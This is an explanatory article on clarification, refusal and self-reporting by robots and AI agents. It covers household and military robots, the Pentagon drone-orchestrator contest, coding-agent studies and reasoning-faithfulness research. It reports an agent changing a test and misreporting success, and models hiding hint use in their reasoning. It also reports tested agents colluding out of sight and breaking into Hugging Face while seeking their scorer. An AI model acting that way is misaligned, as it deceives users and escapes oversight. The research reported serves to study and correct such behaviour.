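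The tests covered 11 tasks, such as putting one of three fruits on a plate, pouring water from one of three cups, and dropping a coloured cube through a slot. Lin and colleagues report that their robot did significantly better than existing systems. But every task began with an ambiguous command, so the tests did not measure how often the robot would ask needless questions about a clear one.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the movement policy generates several possible behaviours, and a language model scores how well the expected outcome of each would fulfil the command. If the command fits more than one, the robot lists the options in a question and uses the answer to update the command.

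### Correcting a robot in mid-task

The tests so far assume that the person's wish stays the same once the robot starts. But she may see it reach for the wrong cup, or change her mind halfway through. She may also have information the robot lacks, such as that someone has just fallen asleep in the room it is about to enter. She then has to redirect the robot mid-task.

This is easiest with a planner that chooses one step at a time, as KnowNo does in longer tasks. Suppose a robot is making coffee to take to the living room, and the person says "Take it to the study instead" when the mug is already full. The software can add her sentence to the language model's input before the next step. Only the destination changes, so the completed steps remain useful. If she says "Make it tea", the input also has to include the fact that the mug contains coffee, or the robot may pour the tea on top.

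The robot can check its confidence again after each correction and ask for help when it is unsure. But KnowNo's guarantee rests on calibration tasks that each had a fixed goal, so it does not cover cases where a person changes her mind. To cover such changes, developers would have to calibrate KnowNo on tasks with interruptions like those the robot will meet.

A robot that receives a new instruction after planning a sequence of tasks must fit the instruction into that plan. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that first checks whether it has understood the instruction. A language model checks whether each action the person mentions matches exactly one of the robot's skills, and whether the instruction includes every location the robot needs. If the person says "put the cups away" without saying where, the robot asks and offers a short list of places, based on the home and the current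 situation. If nothing is unclear, the robot merges the instruction with the tasks under way without asking.

An instruction can pass both checks and still be ambiguous. If someone waiting for a robot to fetch coffee says "bring me some tea", the robot can identify the skill and the location, but not whether she still wants the coffee. This ambiguity arises only because a task is already under way, so a benchmark of single commands cannot test for it.

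Corrections are harder for a robot with a learned movement policy, because it has no list of steps to edit. The software can replace the command the policy receives, so that "put the apple on the plate" becomes "put the peach on the plate". But if every demonstration shows one command carried out from start to finish, none shows what to do when the command changes with the apple already in the gripper. The robot may drop the apple, keep moving it to the plate, or stop.

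Corrections also need to take effect quickly. The robot built by Lin and colleagues produces its movements in batches of 50 steps, and the demonstrations were recorded at 30 steps per second. If the robot finished each batch at that speed before responding to new input, a correction could take up to 1.7 seconds to take effect. That delay may be acceptable when the robot is handling a peach, but not when a cup of hot water is about to spill, so "stop" should interrupt the movement without going through the language model.

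A robot should not obey every correction, either. To test what happens when a person insists, Derner wrote a second exchange for each household, factory and office command, in which the robot asked exactly what the person wanted. If the command was ambiguous, the scripted person clarified it. Otherwise, the person replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead", even if the command was unsafe. The program then had to either carry out the command or refuse.

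CATWAY never carried out an unsafe command, but the experiment hardly tested whether a person's reply could lead it to do so. It decided on 142 unsafe commands once with each of six model versions, and in 849 of these 852 decisions it refused immediately. It asked the person in only three. A version that needs two answers from the language model instead of eleven did carry out one unsafe household command after the person confirmed it, although the confirmation contained no new information about whether the action was safe. By contrast, when the user of the robotic wheelchair arm said that the microwave was open, she gave the robot a fact that it could try to check with its camera.

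## Spoken orders to military robots and drone swarms

The owner of a household robot is usually close enough to see a mistake and correct it, but soldiers often carry out orders far from the officer who gave them, and the situation may have changed by the time they arrive. Officers can't foresee every change, so they deliberately leave some details of an order open. Armies have long-standing routines for telling subordinates how to fill these gaps and for checking that they have understood.

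### How soldiers handle vague orders

An order usually includes the commander's intent, which states the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about. Suppose a platoon has to take a hill so that engineers can build a bridge without the enemy seeing them. When the platoon arrives, the hill is empty, and the enemy is watching the river from a nearby ridge. A lieutenant who knows only the task will stay on the hill, but one who knows the purpose can attack the ridge, or at least report that holding the hill won't protect the engineers.

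A US Army commander can change a plan under way by issuing a fragmentary order, which contains only the changes. If the original order was to take a hill, "Take the ridge instead" changes the objective but not the deadline or the purpose. The lieutenant who receives it still has to work out what else the change affects, such as artillery fire planned for the ridge.

The Army checks understanding at two points. Right after receiving an order, subordinates give a confirmation brief, restating the intent, their own tasks and how these fit with other units' tasks. After making a plan, they give a backbrief, or brief-back, explaining how they will carry out the order. The backbrief can reveal misunderstandings that repeating the order would not. For example, if a lieutenant says he will point his machine guns north when the enemy is expected from another direction, his commander can see that he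 has misunderstood.

To take part in these routines, a machine would have to describe its plan before acting, fit a partial change into that plan, and recognize when its task no longer served the purpose. Describing the plan is probably the easiest of these, because a planner already has one to report. The Army's simulated robotic mule displayed its plan and the main reason for it, though soldiers could not reply. Judging whether a task still serves its purpose is much harder, because the commander states the intent in a few sentences that rely on knowledge officers share.

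### What people say to a robot they cannot see

The US Army Research Laboratory studied how people give a robot orders in their own words. It had hidden people play the robot's part before building the language software, a method called a Wizard of Oz experiment. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes the four experiments and the resulting collection of dialogues, which the laboratory has released to the public.

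Each participant played a commander whose robot was exploring an unfamiliar house-like building. The commander had to find and count things such as doorways, shovels and shoes. The connection was too slow for live video, so commanders worked from text messages, photos they asked for, and a map that the robot's laser scanner built as it moved. They couldn't steer the robot themselves, so they had to tell it what to do.

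One hidden operator, the dialogue manager, listened to the commander and answered by text as if he or she were the robot. When an order was clear enough to carry out, the dialogue manager passed a simplified version to a second hidden operator, the navigator, who drove the robot with a joystick and reported back. The laboratory gradually replaced the dialogue manager with software:

| Experiment | Dialogues | Who answered the commander | Robot and building |
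|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A person typing freely | Real |
| 2 | 30 | A person choosing prepared messages with buttons | Real |
| 3 | 188 | A person choosing prepared messages with buttons | Simulated |
| 4 | 30 | A program with speech recognition | Simulated |

Ninety-three commanders took part in 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each. The collection contains 89,056 utterances, 310,095 words, 5,785 photos and 30 maps. Commanders produced 25,386 of the utterances, the robot's side sent them 31,959 messages, and the rest passed between the two hidden operators.

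### What the commands left out

"Move forward five feet" tells the robot everything it needs to know, but "Take a picture" does not specify what to photograph or who should receive the picture. The researchers rewrote 569 sentences in a formal notation that fills such gaps. In this notation, "take a photo" becomes an order from the commander for the robot to send back an image of whatever is in front of it. People would not want a robot to ask about these details, because the setting supplies them.

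The command "Robot proceed through the doorway" was ambiguous because the robot could see more than one. The commander also told the robot to turn 180 degrees and take a picture. The dialogue manager pointed out that there were several doorways and asked, "The one to my left?" About two seconds later, the commander began to answer, confirming that it was. The navigator then received a precise instruction to move to the doorway between the foyer and the kitchen, turn and send an image.

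The question identified the problem for the commander and suggested a solution. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) points out that a generic "Can you be more specific?" does neither.

Lukin and colleagues cite analyses which found that, during the experiments, commanders came to rely more on landmarks ("move to the door in front of you") and less on distances. They also gave longer orders with several parts as their trust grew. Landmarks save the commander from estimating distances, but the robot has to identify the right object. A robot may therefore receive more ambiguous orders as people come to trust it.

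*Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024) notes that in long conversations of about 320 utterances, commanders also struggled to remember what they had seen, done and asked for. An officer directing many vehicles would have even more to remember, so a robot may need to remind its supervisor of earlier orders as well as question new ones.

### Replacing the hidden operator

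Switching from typing to buttons in the second experiment made the robot's replies more uniform. Commanders gave more instructions in the same 20 minutes, and more of those instructions succeeded, which suggests that the robot did not need to speak as freely as its commander.

The researchers then trained a program on the dialogues from the first two experiments. It classified each order by comparing it with earlier ones, then passed an instruction to the navigator, answered the commander or asked for clarification. In a test on recordings from the third experiment, 61% to 75% of its responses were correct, depending on how the researchers had trained it. More than half of the wrong responses would still have moved the task forward, so at most about one response in five would have been inappropriate. Some wrong responses, for example, would have turned the robot through a slightly different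 angle but still helped with the task.

The program did less well with live commanders. The speech recogniser got a quarter of the words wrong, once turning "turn right 45 degrees" into "turn right for you to grieve". A dialogue program can easily reject that sentence, but it would probably accept a mishearing such as "turn right 40 degrees" without querying it.

In the fourth experiment, the robot's side sent commanders 24,253 words, while in each earlier experiment it sent at most about 11,000 over the same number of dialogues. The commanders used only 320 different words, less than half as many as before. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings became more frequent and that people resorted to simple phrases. Different people took part in each experiment, which may explain some of the change, but the conversations were far from the relaxed ones the laboratory hoped to automate.

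A person still drove the robot in all four experiments. Later prototypes that used the data drove autonomously, first in a simulated building, then with several robots in a simulated outdoor setting, and also with a real ground vehicle. The Army also developed a conversational interface for soldiers, the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface. According to Strachan's *Team Players*, it uses statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier wants.

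### Delegating by plays

Commanders can reduce the misunderstandings that free-form spoken orders cause by defining most details in advance. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who studied how people share work with automation, compared this to a sports team, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know from practice where to run.

In this approach, a play is a named template for a task that lists the steps and the usual choices at each one. The operator can call a play by name and let the software fill in the rest, or specify as many details as she has time for. The software checks that her choices are feasible together.

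For example, a play called "screen the convoy" might send two drones ahead and one behind, 100 metres above the road, until the convoy stops. An officer could call "screen the convoy, stay north of the river" and accept the other settings. The drones don't have to ask how high to fly, and the officer knows what to expect without reading a plan.

But the officer has to remember the settings. If she forgets that the play ends when the convoy stops, the drones may fly home just as an ambush halts it. A play also works only in situations that somebody anticipated. An order to watch the convoy from a distance without alarming the villagers may fit no play, and software that picks the closest match could do something she didn't want. A short brief-back with the play's name and most important settings would reveal both kinds of mistake.

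### Refusing an order and giving the reason

Agreeing on plays does not help when an order is clear but the machine should not carry it out. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. If one fails, the robot should name it. The replies in this table are invented examples for a supply drone:

| Condition | What the robot checks | Possible reply |
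|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do it? | "I don't know how to land on a moving truck." |
| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it? | "The load is too heavy for me." |
| Priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | "I'm delivering blood and will be free in 20 minutes." |
| Social role | Does this person's role oblige me to do it? | "Only the company commander can send me across the river." |
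| Norms | Would it break a rule? | "I'm not allowed to fly over the hospital." |

Each reply calls for a different response from the supervisor, who can remove part of the load, wait 20 minutes or call the company commander. She would not know which to do from a general "Sorry, I cannot do that."

In their software, the conditions about roles and norms combine in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

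Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to do φ (obl) and nothing permits it not to (per). A supervisor's order creates an obligation unless the goal is reserved for an administrator. If φ might harm anyone, including the robot, the robot may decline.

The program checks an order in this sequence:

1. Is the person asking the robot to do something?
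2. Does the robot know a way to do it?
3. Does the rule above make it a goal?
4. Does the attempt fail and, if so, for what reason?

In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot had no reason to object yet, so the order passed the first three checks. Before moving, it used its sonar and refused because there was "no support ahead". The person repeated the order. The robot had now stored that the floor was missing, so the order failed the third check, and the robot answered that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot treated this as an exception to its safety rule and walked when ordered again.

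The dialogue shows that when a robot gives its reason, a supervisor can supply what is missing. But the robot accepted the promise without checking it, much as the wheelchair arm accepted its user's word that the microwave was open. A military robot would need to identify who is speaking and determine which facts that person may overrule. Briggs and Scheutz ran only demonstrations, with user tests still planned. They also wrote the explanations for particular kinds of failure by hand.

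*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that a machine deliberate again when a supervisor overrides its refusal, and that in some cases the supervisor should have no power to override it. How a machine refuses also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) has people compare a robot that lifts a crate heavier than its rated capacity, one that refuses, citing safety, and one that refuses but offers to fetch a dolly. The offer to fetch a dolly is probably the most useful reply to a soldier, who still needs the crate moved.

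A robot that can refuse orders should check every reading of an ambiguous order against its rules before it asks which one the person meant. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* warns that the question could otherwise give people the wrong idea of the robot's moral intentions. If a robot asks which of two ambulances it should block, it implies that it would block either.

### The Pentagon's $100 million challenge

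On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets one person command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles in ordinary language. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls the software an orchestrator, which should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions the vehicles can carry out.

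Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, wanted commanders to state their desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human must always clearly understand "what the system is doing and why".

Companies had until 25 January to enter. They would then go through increasingly difficult rounds, and the organisers would eliminate those that failed one. DroneDJ (2026) reports five phases, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. A later phase covers sharing information about targets, and the last runs from "launch to termination".

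Sample orders from the Pentagon appeared in several reports. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives one about a formation and one about waiting for a threat. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report, gives one about unmanned surface vessels (USVs), and Strachan gives one about following a ship. They sound precise, but all of them leave something open:

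| Order | What it leaves open | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" | The spacing between the craft | The usual setting for that formation |
| "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | What to do if land or a ship is in the way | A check of the map, then a warning or a proposed detour |
| "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure" | Which vessel, and which instruction matters more if the craft can't obey both | A question about the vessel and a stated priority |
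| Hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" | What counts as a threat, and what to do if one crosses | A question before the craft leave |

With the last order, it matters when the drone asks for clarification. The guidance to companies, as quoted by Breaking Defense, requires the software to work over intermittent connections, and the software may eventually have to run without any link to remote computers. If a drone discovers that the order is incomplete only when something crosses the line, it may be unable to reach anyone. It would then have to decide alone whether to attack, follow or merely report, although the commander may have had only one of these in mind. A brief-back before departure would reveal the omission while the commander could still clarify the order.

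The guidance also calls for displays that show realistically whether the vehicles can communicate and what they are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Otherwise, an officer who sees an order marked as sent could believe that a drone has received it. If the plan changed, she would need to know which vehicles had the new order and which were still following the old one.

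An unsigned article in AI Spectrum India reports that the requirements also include logs and a choice of actions from "platform playbooks". The software would interpret ordinary speech, then choose from actions predefined for each vehicle, similar to the plays of Miller and Parasuraman.

### Who translates the order

TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that SpaceX and xAI entered the contest. Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, based on a document dated 25 January, describes another entry, led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Applied Intuition would provide the interface, Noda AI the software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration. A diagram in the document places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines.

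An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that two partners had included the company's open-source model in their bids and that OpenAI's own involvement would be minimal. Two unnamed people said that the model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Several people familiar with the contest thought it important to limit generative AI to translation.

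This limit keeps the model away from some dangerous decisions, but translation involves decisions too. In the SCOUT experiments, the human dialogue manager also translated. When "the doorway" could mean several doorways, the manager noticed, asked about it, and passed on an unambiguous instruction. A model doing this job would have to turn "that vessel" into a particular ship. If it picked the wrong one without asking, the software that controls the drones would receive a clear instruction with no sign of the mistake. Strachan similarly warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, while robots need unambiguous tasks.

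The companies could reduce this risk by sending the translated order back to the commander before the drones act on it. For a ship, this confirmation might be a marker on the map and a sentence with the ship's name, position and course. It would have to be generated from the digital instruction itself, because a language model working from the commander's original words could repeat them correctly while the instruction contained a different ship.

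### What the Pentagon has disclosed since

In the months after the launch, the Pentagon reorganised its drone programmes. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the contest's organisers, the Defense Innovation Unit and the warfare group, now come under a new office for unmanned systems. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a separate command for autonomous warfare and an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it.

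The next news of the orchestrator came on 19 November, when the Pentagon announced that the programme had moved forward (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who is the chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, said that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". The organisers had planned for the challenge to last six months, but it had already run longer. The Pentagon will publish the results when it ends.

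ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that the evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced operators' workload and could connect different kinds of vehicle. Workload is a sensible measure, but software that guessed at every unclear order instead of asking would also reduce it. The evaluators would also need to count misinterpreted orders and note whether the operator caught them before the vehicles moved.

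The public descriptions of the programme do not explain how an entry confirms an order, when it asks about an unclear one, or what it does if nobody answers. The requirement that operators understand what the system is doing and why could cover all of this, or only a display of the vehicles' current tasks. Companies that sell such software are not much more specific. Scout AI, which has no connection with the Army's SCOUT data, says its Fury orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle accepts. The company also says a human operator stays in the loop for supervision, which could mean approving every order beforehand or watching the vehicles carry it out.

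## Software agents that ask before acting and report on what they did

A coding agent carries out a loosely worded request itself, whereas the software in the Pentagon's contest turns an officer's order into instructions for vehicles. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. It may work for many minutes before its user checks on it. She needs it to ask when it can't tell what she meant, and afterwards she often relies on its own account of what it did.

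### What a missing detail costs

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much coding agents gain from asking. They used 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that the problem goes away, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, shorten each report, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail, such as error messages and pieces of code. Six models then worked under three conditions:

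- **Full:** the agent received the original report and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** it received the shortened report and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** it received the shortened report and had to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user. It had the full report and the locations of the files that needed changing, and if these did not contain the answer, it replied that it did not have the information.

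Every model solved significantly more problems when it asked, up to 74% more than in the hidden condition, but none did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked roughly four questions about things they could not find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got only slightly more information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user would not know, and Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed.

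The experiment may overstate the gain from asking questions, because the simulated user was probably more patient and better informed than a real one, and the shortened reports were vaguer than most incomplete reports that people write. On the other hand, Qwen sometimes supplied a missing detail from memory, perhaps because the project was in its training data. This would have raised its score when it asked no questions and made asking look less useful.

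### Telling a complete request from an incomplete one

The agents in that comparison asked because their instructions required it. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full or a shortened report and let it decide whether to ask. The instructions ranged from a neutral remark that the agent could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that questions were critical to success. A good agent would ask whenever the report was shortened, and only then.

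| Model | Neutral: failed to ask | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: failed to ask | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, but made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved both at asking when information was missing and at not asking when a question was not needed. It still missed almost a fifth of the incomplete reports, although the researchers had removed so much that the gaps should have been easy to notice. The experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that noticed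 a gap later would have counted as failing to ask. However, the researchers found that agents rarely recovered if they did not ask early.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a model can be good at programming without being good at asking questions. Qwen 3 Coder solved complete problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, but it never asked a question unless the researchers required it to.

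### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real-world use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

In this study, a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops working. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026. Users who had completed around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

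Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks, and people interrupted those more often.

The study lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
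|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
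| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

In the 32% of interruptions where users supplied context, the agent perhaps should have asked for some of it. Asking at the start would not have helped with the 5% who changed their minds, because they did not yet want something different.

Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the conversations to check. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study therefore shows that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, but not whether it asks about the right things.

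### Why training may discourage questions

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. The agent writes code, the program runs tests on it, and the agent receives a reward if the code passes. For the grading to be fair, the task description has to contain everything the tests check. *Ambig-SWE*, for example, uses 500 problem reports that had been screened to remove those with too little information. But when the description is complete, asking a question can't improve the result, and it uses up a step.

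A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose an agent solves 40% of incomplete tasks by guessing and 80% by asking, a question never helps with a complete task, and each question costs 0.05 of a reward of 1. If a share f of the training tasks are incomplete and the agent can't tell which, asking every time changes its average reward by

0.4f − 0.05.

Asking is worthwhile only if more than 12.5% of the tasks are incomplete. If all of them are complete, the agent loses 0.05 every time it asks and learns to stop asking. It also gets no practice at telling complete tasks from incomplete ones.

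Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their results, and they call for training that does not reward task completion alone. They can't confirm it, because they compared models that differ in many ways. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on complete tasks only and the other on a mixture of complete and incomplete tasks. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, which fits the Sonnet models' better scores, although Claude Haiku 3.5 rarely asked.

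*Asking What Matters* (2026) gives a question a larger training reward if the answer is likely to help, because rewarding every question could produce an agent that asks as indiscriminately as Llama did. To set the rewards, the paper first measures how much different kinds of information improve the agent's success on software tasks. It also considers whether a user could answer the question. The paper covers only a single round of questions before the work starts, so it leaves out gaps that appear only once the agent has read the code.

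*Asking What Matters* reviews other approaches, which train models on examples of good and bad questions, have the agent ask when its estimated uncertainty is high, or reward it for both completing the task and sparing the user effort. Conformal prediction helps household robots decide when to ask, but a coding agent can't easily use it because it rarely has a short list of possible actions with one correct answer.

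### Three accounts of the same work

After the agent finishes, its user may have three sources of information about what it did. Suppose she asks it to fix a date function that fails one test. The agent can't find the bug, so it changes the result the test expects.

- **The reasoning it wrote before acting** might contain the sentence "I can't find the bug, so I'll update the expected value."
- **The report it wrote afterwards** might be "All tests now pass."
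- **The record of its actions** lists the files it changed, including the test.

The report is true, but it would lead her to believe that the function works. She can find the problem by reading the record, but not why the agent changed the test. The agent's reasoning would explain that if it is faithful, but she may not see all of it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, that agent shows a summary of its reasoning and a list of its current tasks. It also asks permission before it edits files or runs commands, unless the user has turned this off.

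SHRDLU built its explanations from a stored record of its goals, so they could not easily differ from what it had done. A language model generates its reasoning and its report the same way it generates any other text, so nothing guarantees that either matches the process behind its actions.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a cause they control. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

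Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on two reasoning models, language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for a higher reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This result matters most for coding agents, because their developers also reward them for passing automatic checks.

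Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and six kinds of hint. One kind changed the order of the options, and he left it out of the main results because it rarely worked. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| Kind of hint | What the model was told | Acknowledged |
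|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Authority | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. Two of the leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, scored 73.1% and 68.3%. Young did not test the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026.

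DeepSeek-R1 was in both tests and scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The higher numbers therefore don't establish that models became more honest after 2025.

The rate also depends heavily on the judge. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of language models, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For hints about the professor, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Perhaps the models often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own analysis. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Some models might also have switched answers without a hint, since Young asked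 each question only once without one.

### Reasoning and final answers

Young also searched the models' reasoning and their final answers separately for words associated with each hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning contained such words, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning contained them and none of the final answers did.

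Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information in their answers, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The instructions asked the model to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A report on an hour of programming has more room for that information, so the figures for quiz answers may not apply to it.

Planted hints also test only influences that the researchers thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies without them. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one answer is wrong. If it also supports each answer with a different argument, the arguments probably did not produce the answers. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but they were still not entirely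 faithful.

Researchers can also change the reasoning itself, as they do with driving models that state their reasons. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task, so a model may rely on its written reasoning for one problem and hardly at all for another.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a supervisor. Some researchers argue that it doesn't have to describe the whole process if it reliably shows signs of dangerous behaviour. One sentence about the expected value would help the user whose agent changed the test, even if the rest of the reasoning had no effect. But if she finds no such sentence, she can't conclude that the agent did nothing wrong.

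### Training a model to admit what it did

OpenAI has instead tried to improve how models report on what they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a method in which a model, after answering, writes a separate report on any rules it broke and anything it was unsure about. The researchers tested the method with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, on tasks designed to provoke cheating or disobedience.

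The method rewards an honest report even if the answer was deceptive. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the answer, since that would give the model a reason to hide it. An agent that changed the test could keep whatever reward it got for passing and earn another by disclosing the change. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure a quarter of the time during ordinary reinforcement learning. In those cases, they trained the model on its report rather than on the task.

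The honesty reward works only if a person or another program can tell whether a report is accurate. This is easy when the record shows that the agent edited a test, but much harder when the agent chose a bad design because it misunderstood the request, since an agent can't confess to a misunderstanding it hasn't noticed. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, that the experiments were fairly small, and that the reports were not always accurate. The method also reveals misbehaviour without preventing it, so a user whose files an agent had deleted would only find out sooner.

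### Can a model report its internal states?

An honest report is of limited use if the model has no access to the causes of its own behaviour. Researchers have tested for such access by putting a known state inside the model. They find the pattern of network activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the network's activity while the model processes an unrelated conversation. Then they ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought" and what the thought is about.

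*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes detect an injected concept and name it correctly. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about capital letters before it had written anything about them, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text. Some other models also detected injected concepts, but less often.

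The experiment needs trials without an injection, because otherwise a model that always claimed to detect something would always be right. The model is told that half the trials are controls, in wording reproduced in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). A second language model then checks whether the answer reports a detection and names the right concept or a closely related one.

Even a correct report may contain invented details. Claude Opus 4.1 described the injected concept as overly intense, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cautions that such descriptions may come from the wording of the question rather than the model's state. The experiments show that a report can sometimes depend on an internal state, but not that a coding agent can correctly explain why it preferred one design to another. Researchers can check a report about an injected concept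 because they chose the concept, but nobody has a list of the real causes of an ordinary decision.

### Reconstructing the motives of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning.

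Language-model agents labeled the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. According to the labels, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help the others.

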